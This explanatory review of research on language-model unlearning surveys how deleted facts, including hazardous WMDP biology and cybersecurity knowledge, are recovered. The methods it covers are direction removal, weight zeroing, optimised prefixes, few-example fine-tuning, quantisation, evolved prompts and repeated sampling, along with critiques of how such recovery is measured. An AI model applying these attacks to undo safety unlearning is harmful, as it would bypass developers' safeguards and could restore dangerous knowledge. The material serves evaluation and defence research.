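If the researchers are right, any model that has already learned the subject could be unable to meet the white-box standard. But the study covers particular models and methods, and, as the business magazine Inc. Russia points out, it doesn't prove that complete removal is impossible.

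### What undid RMU in 2024

The idea that unlearning mostly adds noise is older than the 2026 study. It grew out of attacks on RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that Li and colleagues put forward in the revised version of their WMDP paper. RMU trains the model to minimise, in simplified form,

‖h′(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h′(retain) − h(retain)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at one early layer of the original model, and h′ is the hidden state at the same layer of the model in training. The vector u points in a random direction that the developer draws once and keeps fixed, and c is a large constant. The first term pushes the hidden states for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. The second, with weight α, keeps the hidden states for ordinary text where they were, and neither term refers to any particular fact.

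Łucki and colleagues attacked a public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. RMU had lowered the model's biology score on WMDP from 64.4% to 29.9%, while lowering its score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, by one point. The model answered hazardous questions with gibberish. Its hidden states also grew abruptly at the layer RMU had targeted, as if a large vector were being added there.

If the added vector is roughly the same for every hazardous question, an attacker can estimate it from the average difference between the unlearned and the original model, and then subtract that component. With v for the estimated direction, scaled to length one, the corrected hidden state is

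h″ = h′ − (h′ · v) v

An early attempt used a single direction for all layers and raised accuracy to 54.2%, recovering about 70% of the lost accuracy. Łucki and colleagues then allowed a different direction at each layer and reached 64.7%, slightly above the original score. At least on the biology questions, the first attempt seems to have missed the remaining 30% because the attack was too weak, rather than because RMU had removed that knowledge more deeply.

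They also tested NPO and DPO (direct preference optimisation), using DPO to train the same model to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives the biology score in percent after each attack, with the normalised recovery in brackets.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
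| Setting selected weights to zero | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Adding optimised text before the question | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6 (92%) | 52.7 (66%) | 57.0 (80%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |

RMU resisted the logit lens best but was the weakest method against every other attack. A developer who had tested only with the logit lens would have picked the method that was easiest to undo. RMU was even easier to undo than ordinary refusal training, although unlearning is meant to remove knowledge rather than just train the model to withhold it. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like safety training, mainly obscures knowledge.

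The attack that set weights to zero recovered knowledge by removing weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general ability. In the RMU model, these made up 0.9% of the total. If they had stored the hazardous knowledge, zeroing them should have kept the score low. Instead, the score rose by 24 points, so these weights were mainly suppressing the knowledge.

The fine-tuning on unrelated examples used the retain set, the general material that unlearning is supposed to leave alone and that by definition doesn't overlap with the forget set. Fine-tuning on ten examples lowered the model's MMLU score by less than 2 points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

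In one of the attacks, Łucki and colleagues used six questions to optimise a piece of text that kept RMU's noise from starting when placed before a hazardous question. Finding such text takes gradients, and so requires the weights, but anyone who can send inputs to the same model can then use it.

NPO resisted recovery better than RMU. It may have removed more knowledge, or it may just have damaged the model more, and a badly damaged model can fail a recovery test while still containing the facts. NPO had already lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, and removing the directions lowered it further to 45.6%.

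Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU was meant to protect only against black-box attackers, and that its designers, Li and colleagues, had already reported that fine-tuning could undo it. The results are evidence about where the knowledge is, but much weaker evidence about whether RMU protects a hosted model whose users can only ask questions.

In a newer study of the same family of methods, *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness. They found this vector by training a small classifier to tell true from untrue answers by the model's hidden states. On Zephyr-7B, adding a random vector lowered the WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, and adding the truthfulness vector lowered it almost as far, to 28.2%. The truthfulness vector also raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of truthful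 answers from 55.0% to 62.3%. Two models can therefore have almost the same low score on hazardous questions even though unlearning changed them in quite different ways.

Dang and colleagues also trained a version that removes a direction from the hidden states for hazardous text instead of adding one. When the direction was random, the WMDP score hardly changed, ending at 50.2%, whereas adding a large random vector to the same model's hidden states ruins the score. One would expect this difference if the added vector only obscures knowledge that is still there.

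They give a mathematical reason why a random vector has little to do with any given concept. For a random direction u and a concept direction λ, both of length one in a space of d dimensions,

P(|u · λ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 2)

when ε is above a small threshold. Zephyr-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. With ε = 0.05, the probability is at least 98.8% that the two directions are almost at right angles. This may also explain why Łucki and colleagues could strip out the noise direction with so little loss. Very little of what the model uses to answer questions lies along it.

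### Attacks without the original model

The most effective of these methods compare the unlearned model with the original. An attacker who had the original would have nothing to recover. Łucki and colleagues therefore also developed a version of their direction attack that doesn't need the original model.

Tests of LUNAR, a later unlearning method, suggest how much harder an attack is without the original model. LUNAR retrains one matrix in one MLP so that the model answers questions about the deleted material with replies like "I don't know". Its developers had reported that it withstood several white-box attacks, including the logit lens. In a red-teaming experiment on Llama-2-7B, with facts from invented legal contracts, an attacker with both the original and unlearned models found that LUNAR's change to the matrix was close to rank one, like a ROME edit, and recovered all the answers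 by removing the change's main component.

Without the original model, the attacker compared the unlearned model's hidden states on questions it declined with those on questions it answered. This showed which of the 32 layers LUNAR had changed and gave almost the same direction as the comparison with the original had. Removing that direction recovered 45% of the answers on the first try, against about 5% before the attack. Higher and lower settings of the same attack produced garbled or wrong replies. An attacker without the original can therefore recover much less than the best published white-box rates suggest, at least with this method, but far more than an ordinary user can.

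### Recovery through compression

Deleted knowledge can also come back without anyone trying to recover it. People who run language models often quantise them, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If neighbouring values are 0.01 apart and unlearning moved a weight by 0.0005, then in about 19 cases out of 20 the weight will round to the same value as it would have without unlearning.

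Experiments with TOFU's invented authors show how much quantisation can reverse unlearning. Three unlearning methods lowered the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the right answers about the deleted authors from 0.99 to less than 0.09. A reference model that had never seen those authors gave the same answers 0.10, so by this measure the deletion looked complete. Quantising the unlearned models to 4 bits raised the probability to 0.67 for a variant of gradient ascent, 0.65 for RMU and 0.21 for SimNPO. Quantising to 8 bits made hardly any difference.

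The rounding explanation fits the differences between the methods. SimNPO had changed the weights two to four times as much as the other two methods, and larger changes are harder to round away. It also held up better against light pruning, which compresses a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. With 20% of the weights pruned, the probability of the right answers was 0.33 for SimNPO and above 0.96 for the other two. With 30% pruned, it was above 0.93 for all three. The models' general performance stayed good throughout, so a developer who checked only that would have noticed nothing wrong.

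A user who compresses an open-weight model to run it on a laptop may unintentionally restore facts the developer deleted. The same can happen on a hosted service if the company tests the full model and then serves a compressed one. An evaluator would find the problem by asking the compressed model ordinary questions, but only someone with the weights can produce that model before release.

### Repairing a model and reading a fact out of it

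Patil and colleagues' logit-lens attacks only read the hidden states, whereas most later attacks change the model first. A defender of unlearning can object that this produces a different model. Its score would then show what someone can build from the unlearned weights, and the attacker may have supplied some of the knowledge.

The strength of this objection depends on what the attacker puts into the model, and resetting neurons puts in quite a lot. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 460,000 neurons, each with roughly 12,000 weights. Resetting a few dozen neurons restores several hundred thousand weights from a model that knew the answers, and the control with random neurons doesn't settle whether those weights contain some of the facts. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that a model usually gets a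 fact wrong only after changes to many neurons. 凤凰网 gives the range as 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to hold most of the answers to a large set of questions by themselves, though they could hold a part that many of those answers need.

Removing a direction adds much less information to the model. Łucki and colleagues estimated their directions from questions GPT-4 wrote using the forget set, not from the test questions, and applied the same directions to every test question. A single correction can remove an obstacle to answering, but it can't supply 1,273 different answers. The ten unrelated examples contain no hazardous biology either.

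Deeb and Roger built their test of unlearning around this objection. They gave the attacker some of the deleted facts to train on, then tested the model on other deleted facts that nobody could guess from the first group. According to 凤凰网, the attack recovered 88% of the model's original accuracy. The training may have taught the model how to answer such questions, but it contained no clue to the answers, so they must have come from what was left in the weights.

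Some attacks fail this standard. In another experiment on LUNAR, the attacker rewarded the model whenever its reply came close enough to the true answer, and first-try success rose from 5% to 60%. The reward depends on the true answer, so it feeds information about the deleted facts back into the model. Before this training, the model already gave the right answer within 16 tries for about 30% of the questions, which suggests that the training partly amplified knowledge the model still had. It is hard to tell how much of the rest of the improvement came from teaching the model the answers.

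The objection is weakest against compression, because rounding the weights uses no training data, questions or copy of the original model. Rounding can't add facts, so whatever the compressed model answers about TOFU's invented authors must come from the unlearned weights.

The objection is stronger when applied to what the attacker gets. Most of these rates count multiple-choice answers, and a model that picks the right letter may still be unable to write the answer out. Łucki and colleagues got the RMU model to converse again by putting the optimised text before a question, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that restored the highest test scores didn't always restore its ability to converse.

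## The case that questions alone are enough

In some black-box tests, attackers have recovered so many deleted facts that access to the weights could hardly have helped them recover more. If those results hold in general, keeping a model's weights secret does little to protect what its developer has deleted. The 2023 paraphrase attack recovered between 10% and 51% of the facts deleted from GPT-J. In newer attacks, a second language model writes the questions and revises the ones that fail, and some of the reported recovery rates are much higher.

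### Forty questions about two invented authors

The most striking rates come from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at UMass Amherst and Microsoft. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on TOFU's 200 invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Four of these change the weights: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which penalises the true answer and rewards a plausible alternative. The other two leave the weights unchanged and add text or learned vectors to the input. The researchers didn't attack these two because they did so badly on the standard forgetting test as the number of authors grew.

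The researchers attacked models that had unlearned two of the authors, using 20 questions about each. An attacker model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote prompts in eight styles, or suites, including role-play, hypothetical framings and multiple choice. A judge model scored each reply for leakage from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success. The attacker revised the prompts that failed and tried again. The table gives the attack's success rates in percent, next to each method's score on the standard test, where 1 is best.

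| Method | Standard test | Weakest suite | Average of eight | Best suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 47.5 | 72.8 | 87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 50.0 | 74.7 | 85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 45.0 | 75.3 | 90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 70.0 | 84.3 | 95.0 |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5 | – |

The study's summary pairs scores above 0.91 on the standard test with success rates of 72.8% to 84.3%, but the highest rate was for RMU, which scored only 0.765. For the three methods that did well on the test, the average success rate was 73% to 75%. Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

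The averages understate what a persistent attacker could recover, because they count each suite separately. Someone who tried all eight suites on every question would recover at least as many facts as the best suite alone, which recovered 85% to 95% by the judge's count.

The most important figure for judging the value of keeping the weights secret is the questions' 87.5% success rate before unlearning. Someone who used the weights to undo the unlearning completely would restore that rate. On this measure, the weights could add only 3 to 15 percentage points to what questions alone recover.

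But an attacker can't just reuse prompts that succeeded on another model. Gupta and colleagues compared leakage scores for the same question and suite across the four models and found correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. What leaks badly after one unlearning method may not leak after another, so an attacker or evaluator has to search each model separately.

### How a model passes one test and fails the other

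The standard test, Forget Quality, doesn't require the model to write anything. It turns TOFU's comparison between the unlearned model and the reference model into a single number. The evaluator computes each model's truth ratio for every question, which is the probability of the false answers relative to that of the paraphrased true one, and then measures the largest gap between the two sets of ratios:

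D = max |F(unlearned) − F(reference)|

Here F is the share of questions with a truth ratio below a given value, and the maximum is over all values. Forget Quality is the p-value of this comparison, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models behaved alike. A score near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference, but the models may still differ. With only 40 questions, D must exceed 0.3 for the p-value to fall below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

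NPO, SimNPO and AltPO still scored between 0.942 and 0.994 on Forget Quality with 20 deleted authors and 400 questions, so the small sample isn't the whole explanation. Forget Quality uses the original wording of each question and prewritten answers, and it compares the ratios as a group, not question by question. A model can therefore match the reference on this metric and still write out a deleted fact when asked.

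It's less clear how much the clever prompting contributed. The "direct" suite, which adds little to the original question, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, more often than the average of all eight suites for three of the four models. Gupta and colleagues don't report the judge's scores for the original English questions with nothing added. Without that baseline, we can't rule out that the gap between the two tests comes largely from how they score a model.

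The researchers did ask the plain questions in seven other languages, and only 2.95% of the replies leaked. For this test, however, they counted a reply as a leak when it shared enough words with the reference answer. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese would share almost no words with them, and the measured leak rate in those three languages was zero. The researchers warn against comparing the 2.95% directly with the attack rates.

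### What the judge counted as a leak

To check the judge, one of the researchers read ten replies without seeing their scores and agreed with seven of the judge's decisions. In one of the other three cases, the model called an author's parents an architect and a journalist. His father was a florist and his mother a game developer, but the judge gave the reply a leakage score of 0.74. Another reply gave the true answer about an author's themes word for word and scored only 0.41. A third disclosed the fact and scored 0.19, just too low to count. Even the best threshold would have got two of the ten replies wrong.

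Gupta and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the true answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) note in *Leak@k* that TOFU's reference answers are full sentences in which only a few words carry the sensitive information. A false reply with the same sentence structure can therefore overlap heavily with the true one, as the reply about the architect and the journalist did. The correlation may partly reflect both measures giving high scores to such false replies, so it is weaker support for the judge's scores than it seems.

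The study also did not attack a model that had never seen the two authors, although the Forget Quality metric already relies on such a model. It compares the results only with the model before unlearning, which shows how high the rate can go but not how much of it comes from guessing. Guessing is plausible because in the study's main example, a SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from his name.

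Other replies can't be guesses. The AltPO model reproduced, word for word, a sentence saying that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. Questions alone clearly recovered some deleted facts from these models, but because the control is missing, it's impossible to say what share of the 73% to 84% were genuine recoveries rather than guesses.

### Prompts that evolve

Gupta and colleagues based their attack on the one in *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, February 2026), which searches for a good prompt by a kind of breeding. An attacker model writes 1,500 variants of a question, and a judge scores the target's reply to each one. The attacker then keeps the 20 most promising prompts, writes 80 new variants of each, and continues with smaller numbers for three more rounds. The attack stops as soon as one prompt succeeds, and tries at most 4,220 prompts per fact.

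The table shows the success rates, in percent, of REBEL, of asking the question once, and of drawing 1,000 replies at random without improving the prompt. The TOFU figures are for 400 questions put to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the WMDP figures are for 100 biology questions put to a Llama model with 8 billion.

| Method | TOFU, once | TOFU, 1,000 replies | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, once | WMDP, 1,000 replies | WMDP, REBEL |
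|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.3 | 60.0 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 18.8 | 36.3 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| AltPO | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.0 | – | – | – |
| "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.0 | 4.8 | 22.0 | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| "I don't know" (plain training) | 0.5 | 3.3 | 22.0 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| RMU | 0.3 | 1.8 | 16.5 | – | – | – |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| UNDIAL | – | – | – | 26 | 51 | 85 |

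REBEL recovered more in every case than 1,000 repeated replies did. It also had about four times as many tries, which may explain part of its lead on the SimNPO model, where repeated replies recovered 45%. Extra tries are less likely to explain the jump from 5% to 22% on the model trained with DPO to say "I don't know", because doubling the replies from 500 to 1,000 had added only a quarter of a percentage point.

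On TOFU, REBEL's rates are much lower than those of Gupta and colleagues, especially for RMU (16.5% against 84.3%). The two studies differ in their models, the number of deleted authors, and their judges. Rybak and colleagues told REBEL's judge to be strict, and it rejected replies that contained only traces of the answer, even when they scored around 0.8.

REBEL's attacker also has help that a real one would lack. It sees the true answer, with instructions not to put it in the prompt, and the judge's scores show when it is getting closer. The instruction doesn't always work. In one published example, the fact to recover was that an author grew up in Karachi, and the evolved prompts named the city. The target model had already given the city in reply to the original question, but the judge had failed to count it.

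The WMDP rates are harder to interpret. For these questions the attacker sees the probability of each option, which many services don't reveal, and succeeds if any of its prompts makes the right letter the most probable. If each rewording made a model without the relevant knowledge pick one of the four letters at random, ten rewordings would produce the right letter at least once 94% of the time. Some of the published rewordings also change the question's meaning. Running the same search towards a wrong option would show how much of the 93% comes from steering the model to an answer rather than recovering knowledge, but Rybak and colleagues don't report such a test.

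### Fifty tries at two percent

An attacker doesn't even have to change the question. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Most unlearning tests instead take the most probable token at every step, so they miss a fact that the model would reveal in one of every 50 sampled replies.

If each reply independently has a probability p of containing the fact, the probability that at least one of k replies contains it is

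1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each reply independently has a 2% chance of revealing the fact, the chance that at least one of 50 replies reveals it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 128 replies, it is 92%. Someone running a short script can therefore probably recover a fact that a single reply would rarely reveal.

Models leak less evenly than the formula assumes. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 replies to each question from a small Llama model that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors, and used a second model to check whether each reply implied the true answer. From the number of leaking replies c among all n, they estimated the chance of at least one leak in k replies as

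1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. After NPO, the average rate was 20.6% for one reply and 74.5% for 128. If every question had leaked 20.6% of the time, ten replies would have been enough to reach 90%. The slower rise means that the model gives some answers readily and others almost never.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also ran a control that the other two studies lack. A model retrained without the 20 authors, and so with nothing to recover, gave the right answer 16.9% of the time with one reply and 62.2% of the time with the best of 128. Similarly, a model that had never seen a news article about the renumbering of Poland's 666 bus to Hel gave the correct new number, 669, among 64 replies.

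The original model reached 88.6% with 128 replies, so training on the authors had added 26 points to the score from guessing. Of those points, 12 remained after NPO and 21 after GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the other authors. Four other methods scored below the retrained model. Repeated sampling recovers some deleted knowledge, but much less than one might infer from the raw 74.5%.

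Sampling works because the first revealing token is often the only obstacle. Unlearning may make the first piece of "Lisbon" improbable after "Vasquim was born in", but once a random draw produces it, the rest of the word is very likely to follow. Whoever runs the model can prevent many such draws by sampling only from the most probable tokens. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled only from the tokens making up the top 20% of the probability, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more replies. A hosted service can impose this limit on its users, but someone with the weights can remove it.

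### Trained on some wordings, asked in others

Input-only attacks are possible at all because of what unlearning methods optimise. Most of them minimise a sum of two terms:

E(forget)[ℓ(answer | question)] + λ E(retain)[ℓ′(answer | question)]

The first term is an average over the forget set and penalises the model for giving the deleted answers. The second is an average over material the model should keep, and λ sets the balance between them. Both cover only particular pairs of questions and answers. They omit the thousands of other ways to ask where Vasquim was born, so the developer has to hope that the change carries over to them. The change must also not affect answers to similar questions about other people, which the second term protects.

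Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, found a case where unlearning failed after a trivial change to the input. They tested eight methods on three families of models with WMDP's biology questions, which they reworded, translated or preceded with irrelevant text. One method, ELM, had lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 66.5% to about 30%. Putting meaningless Hindi text before each question raised it to 57.3%, recovering roughly three quarters of the lost accuracy. English or Latin filler raised it to only 39%, and translating the questions themselves into Hindi had no effect. With the Hindi filler, small classifiers trained on the hidden states could also predict the answers again, so the filler had interfered with the suppression inside the model.

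These changes had little effect on the other seven methods. RMU's score on Zephyr-7B stayed between 26% and 34% under every rewording, and Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge robustly. Łucki and colleagues contradict this, having raised the score of an RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 54% with a piece of optimised text. The fixed list of rewordings didn't include such an input, and Łucki and colleagues needed the model's weights to find one.

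The forget set covers an equally narrow range of answers. Training against "She was born in Lisbon" may leave "Lisbon is her home town" fairly probable. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this explanation by repeatedly sampling from the model during unlearning and adding its leaking replies to the forget set. Leakage after 128 replies fell to 4.1%, far below the 62.2% for a model that was never trained on the authors, so the new model must be avoiding even answers it could have guessed. They sampled from the same questions they later used for the test, so the result doesn't show whether the method also protects against new ones.

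A question can also recover a deleted fact through related facts that the developer left in place. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that most methods remove isolated facts without accounting for what a model can infer from related ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) is a benchmark built around questions that take several steps of this kind to answer. Suppose a model no longer gives Vasquim's birthplace but retains the facts that she was born in the same hospital as her brother and that the hospital is in Lisbon. A question that combines these two facts gets the answer without using the deleted one. A model retrained without the sentence about her birthplace could answer it too, if it had learned the other two facts.

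## The case that recovery rates overstate what a model still knows

The case for white-box testing and the case that questions are enough both depend on the assumption that a correct answer under attack comes from a fact the model still held. But the attack may have taught the model the fact, put a hint in the prompt, or repaired a model that deletion had damaged so badly that it could no longer answer questions on any subject. The model may also have guessed from related knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that the usual tests don't rule out such explanations and can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is.

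### Answers that come from the attack

Evaluators usually assume that relearning on the retain set can't teach a model anything about the forget set. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption on TOFU's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model then did significantly better on questions it hadn't seen, which were supposed to be unrelated to the ones it trained on. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU and so had no deleted facts to recover, which means the whole gain came from the training.

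The experiment doesn't show what the model learned. It may have learned patterns in the invented biographies, for example that authors with Kuwaiti names mostly come from Kuwait, or how to spot the right option in questions of this type. In either case, an attack that trains on the remaining TOFU authors could appear to recover deleted facts from a model that no longer has them.

A prompt can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had raised an RMU model's biology score on WMDP to 54% by placing 100 optimised tokens before each question, and Feng and colleagues estimated whether those tokens could have contained the answers. With a vocabulary of about 32,000, each token can carry up to 15 bits, so 100 tokens can carry about 1,500. Naming one of four options takes 2 bits. Getting 55% of 1,300 questions right would therefore take at most about

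1,300 × 0.55 × log₂ 4 ≈ 1,430 bits

Łucki and colleagues optimised the text on six questions, whose correct letters amount to 12 bits, so it can hardly have contained the answers to the rest of the test, even though it was just long enough to hold them. The warning that a prompt may itself supply the answers applies better to attacks that optimise a separate prompt for every fact with access to the true answer, as REBEL does.

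To support the estimate, Feng and colleagues also trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then used seven questions to optimise a text on that copy. When they placed the text before the questions, the score of the original model, which had never trained on the test, rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set. But the original model had already learned some biology, and the text may just have helped it use what it knew. Running the same optimisation on a copy that hadn't memorised the test would help separate the two explanations.

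### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

The kind of attack Łucki and colleagues used looks much weaker when the model has to write its answers. Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy, close to the original model's, when they scored the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when they checked whether the model wrote the correct answer itself. The attack's optimised text made little difference to the written answers.

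Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap. They restored accuracy to about its original level when answers were scored by letter, but not when they were scored by the probability of each answer's text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Shone and Dunlap found the reverse in 14 of 23 unlearned models, which did badly when scored by letter but still ranked the text of the right answer first. Scoring by letter can therefore overstate what an attack recovers and understate what a model still knows before the attack.

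The choice of task can even change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues compared methods with the adversarial compression ratio, a measure of memorisation:

ACR(y) = length of y ÷ length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce y

If a four-token prompt produces a ten-token answer, the ratio of answer length to prompt length is 2.5, and the prompt was probably too short to spell out the answer. For each WMDP question, one study searched for the shortest added text that drew out the right answer, and counted a success if that text was short enough. When the model only had to choose among the four letters, RMU and NPO lowered the success rate slightly. When the correct letter had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, both lowered it a lot. When the model had to write the answer, RMU lowered the rate, but NPO raised it above the original model's.

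Recovery also depends on what the attacker knows about the deletion. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from full documents, and retrained each on both kinds of data. Relearning usually took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. An attacker who doesn't know how the developer deleted the facts may therefore be unable to match some published rates.

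They propose that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways people will actually use it. In practice, this means setting a fixed limit on the information attackers may add and reporting how much leaks in each answer format. They also recommend memorisation tests as a strict standard. If a short prompt makes the model produce a long deleted passage, the deletion has failed, but failing to find such a prompt is inconclusive.

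The information budget is the hardest of these to apply. Counting the bits in a prompt gives an upper limit on the information it could supply to the model, but that limit can be far above what the attacker had to supply, as with the 100-token text. Feng and colleagues call their own measures heuristic.

### Repairing a damaged model

Gradient ascent can damage a model so much that a low score on the forget set is weak evidence of deletion. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, used it on Zephyr-7B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The average score on the two subjects fell from 54.6% to 24.5%, which is what guessing would give. But accuracy on general questions also fell, from 60.4% to 26.3%, because the model had lost the ability to answer almost anything.

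They then trained it on 50 documents from the forget set, and its average score on the two hazardous subjects rose by 16.5 percentage points, or 55% of what it had lost. Part of that gain may not come from recovering deleted facts. A working model that had never read any hazardous biology would still score above chance by ruling out implausible options and using ordinary biology. An attack that gets a broken model working again also restores this ability, which raises the recovery rate.

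Repair can't explain every recovery. In the same study, an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.9% to 69.4% in biology under the same attack, almost back to the original 69.8%. Its general accuracy was 64.7% before the attack and 64.6% after it, so there was hardly anything to repair. The scores of three models whose unlearning had almost no effect changed by less than one point under the attack, so the 50 documents added little for a model that already knew the subject, though they might still teach something to a model that didn't.

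Damage to a model can also make its recovery rate too low. Gradient ascent left Llama-3.1-8B scoring 26.8% on general questions, and it still scored only 28.7% after the attack. Its score on the hazardous subjects did not recover.

Comparing general accuracy before and after an attack exposes both problems. Ataee and Triantafillou also offer a check that needs no attack. For a given set of texts, they measure how strongly the model's prediction error depends on each weight, and how much unlearning changed this pattern. They then compute

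ρ = change on general text ÷ the larger of the changes on forget-set text and on closely related text

Ataee and Triantafillou class an update as "globally destructive" if ρ is at least 0.75 and the change on general text exceeds a small minimum. On Llama-3.1-8B, ρ is about 2.2 for gradient ascent and 0.03 for RMU. When ρ is high, a low forget-set score may come from general damage, but they stress that ρ can't show whether knowledge is gone.

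### Training on some deleted facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already answered the objection that an attack teaches the model the facts it seems to recover, by training on some deleted facts and testing on others. For example, a developer might delete the years in which Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and Pac-Man came out (1980). The attacker trains the model on the first year and asks for the second. The first gives no clue to the second, but the training may undo a general habit of not answering such questions, if that habit is all that unlearning added.

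The researchers divided each set of questions into five parts of 157 questions, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They deleted the facts using plain sentences but attacked and tested with multiple-choice questions. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff, and training on wrong answers. To keep broken models out of the main results, they allowed unlearning to reduce accuracy by at most 5% on material the model was meant to keep.

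Three of Deeb and Roger's four datasets cover facts from the model's original training. The first consists of 20th-century events and their years. The second groups MMLU subjects into ten categories with little overlap. The third is a reduced version of WMDP, whose full biology and cybersecurity sets contain near-duplicates and groups of questions built on the same template. Training on one of these questions could give away the answer to another, so Deeb and Roger filtered the 3,260 questions down to 785.

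Their recovery rate is

accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every combination of these three datasets and three methods. Because the original model received the same training, any general improvement at multiple-choice questions should raise both models' scores. But the rate doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a model that guessed at random would have a "recovery rate" of 36%. A rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of 61.6%, or 81% of the original's lead over chance. That is still far too high to fit the idea that the methods had removed most of the information.

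Deeb and Roger also checked whether the attack can recover facts that are certainly still in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze that half and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them hadn't changed. After the attack, it rose to 83%.

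Results from biology and cybersecurity fit the same explanation. Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few forget-set texts from either subject brought back knowledge of the other. A few biology texts can't teach a model much about computer security, so the training more likely disabled something that was suppressing both.

### The birthdays that did not come back

The fourth dataset gave a different result. Deeb and Roger generated random names, gave each a random year of birth and taught these to the model in a short extra round of training. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for GradDiff and training on wrong answers were below 35%.

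That figure may amount to no recovery. As a control, Deeb and Roger ran the attack on a model that had never learned the birthdays, which scored 31.2% at best. If the model that had learned them answered 98% correctly, as in the experiment with frozen layers, the control's recovery rate would be 32%. The control scored above 25% partly because they reported the best result over several learning rates and training lengths, which favours lucky runs.

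An earlier version of the paper reported that the attack recovered the birthdays too. A reviewer's question led the researchers to find that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery after GradDiff and training on wrong answers disappeared. They suspect that facts learned in a short later round of training are stored more superficially and easier to remove. The randomness of the facts could also matter, and one dataset isn't enough to tell.

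The 88% figure covers three methods and facts from the model's original training, tested with multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that unlearning always fails. It also suggests caution about tests such as TOFU, which teach the model invented facts just before deleting them and may make deletion look easier than it is.

### Which objections the reply answers

Repair is unlikely to explain the 88%, since the main results come only from models that still worked well. A hint in the prompt can't explain the results either, because the attack doesn't use an optimised prompt. But this also means that the results can't rule out hints as an explanation for the recovery rates of attacks that do use optimised prompts.

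Teaching is harder to rule out completely. Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5 shows that training can improve answers about seemingly unrelated facts. Deeb and Roger measured this effect only for the random birthdays, where it was at most about 6 points above chance. For the other three datasets, they rely on how they chose the questions. The effect is probably similar for the years of real events, because those questions also use four years as options. It could be larger for MMLU and WMDP, where the wrong options vary much more in quality.

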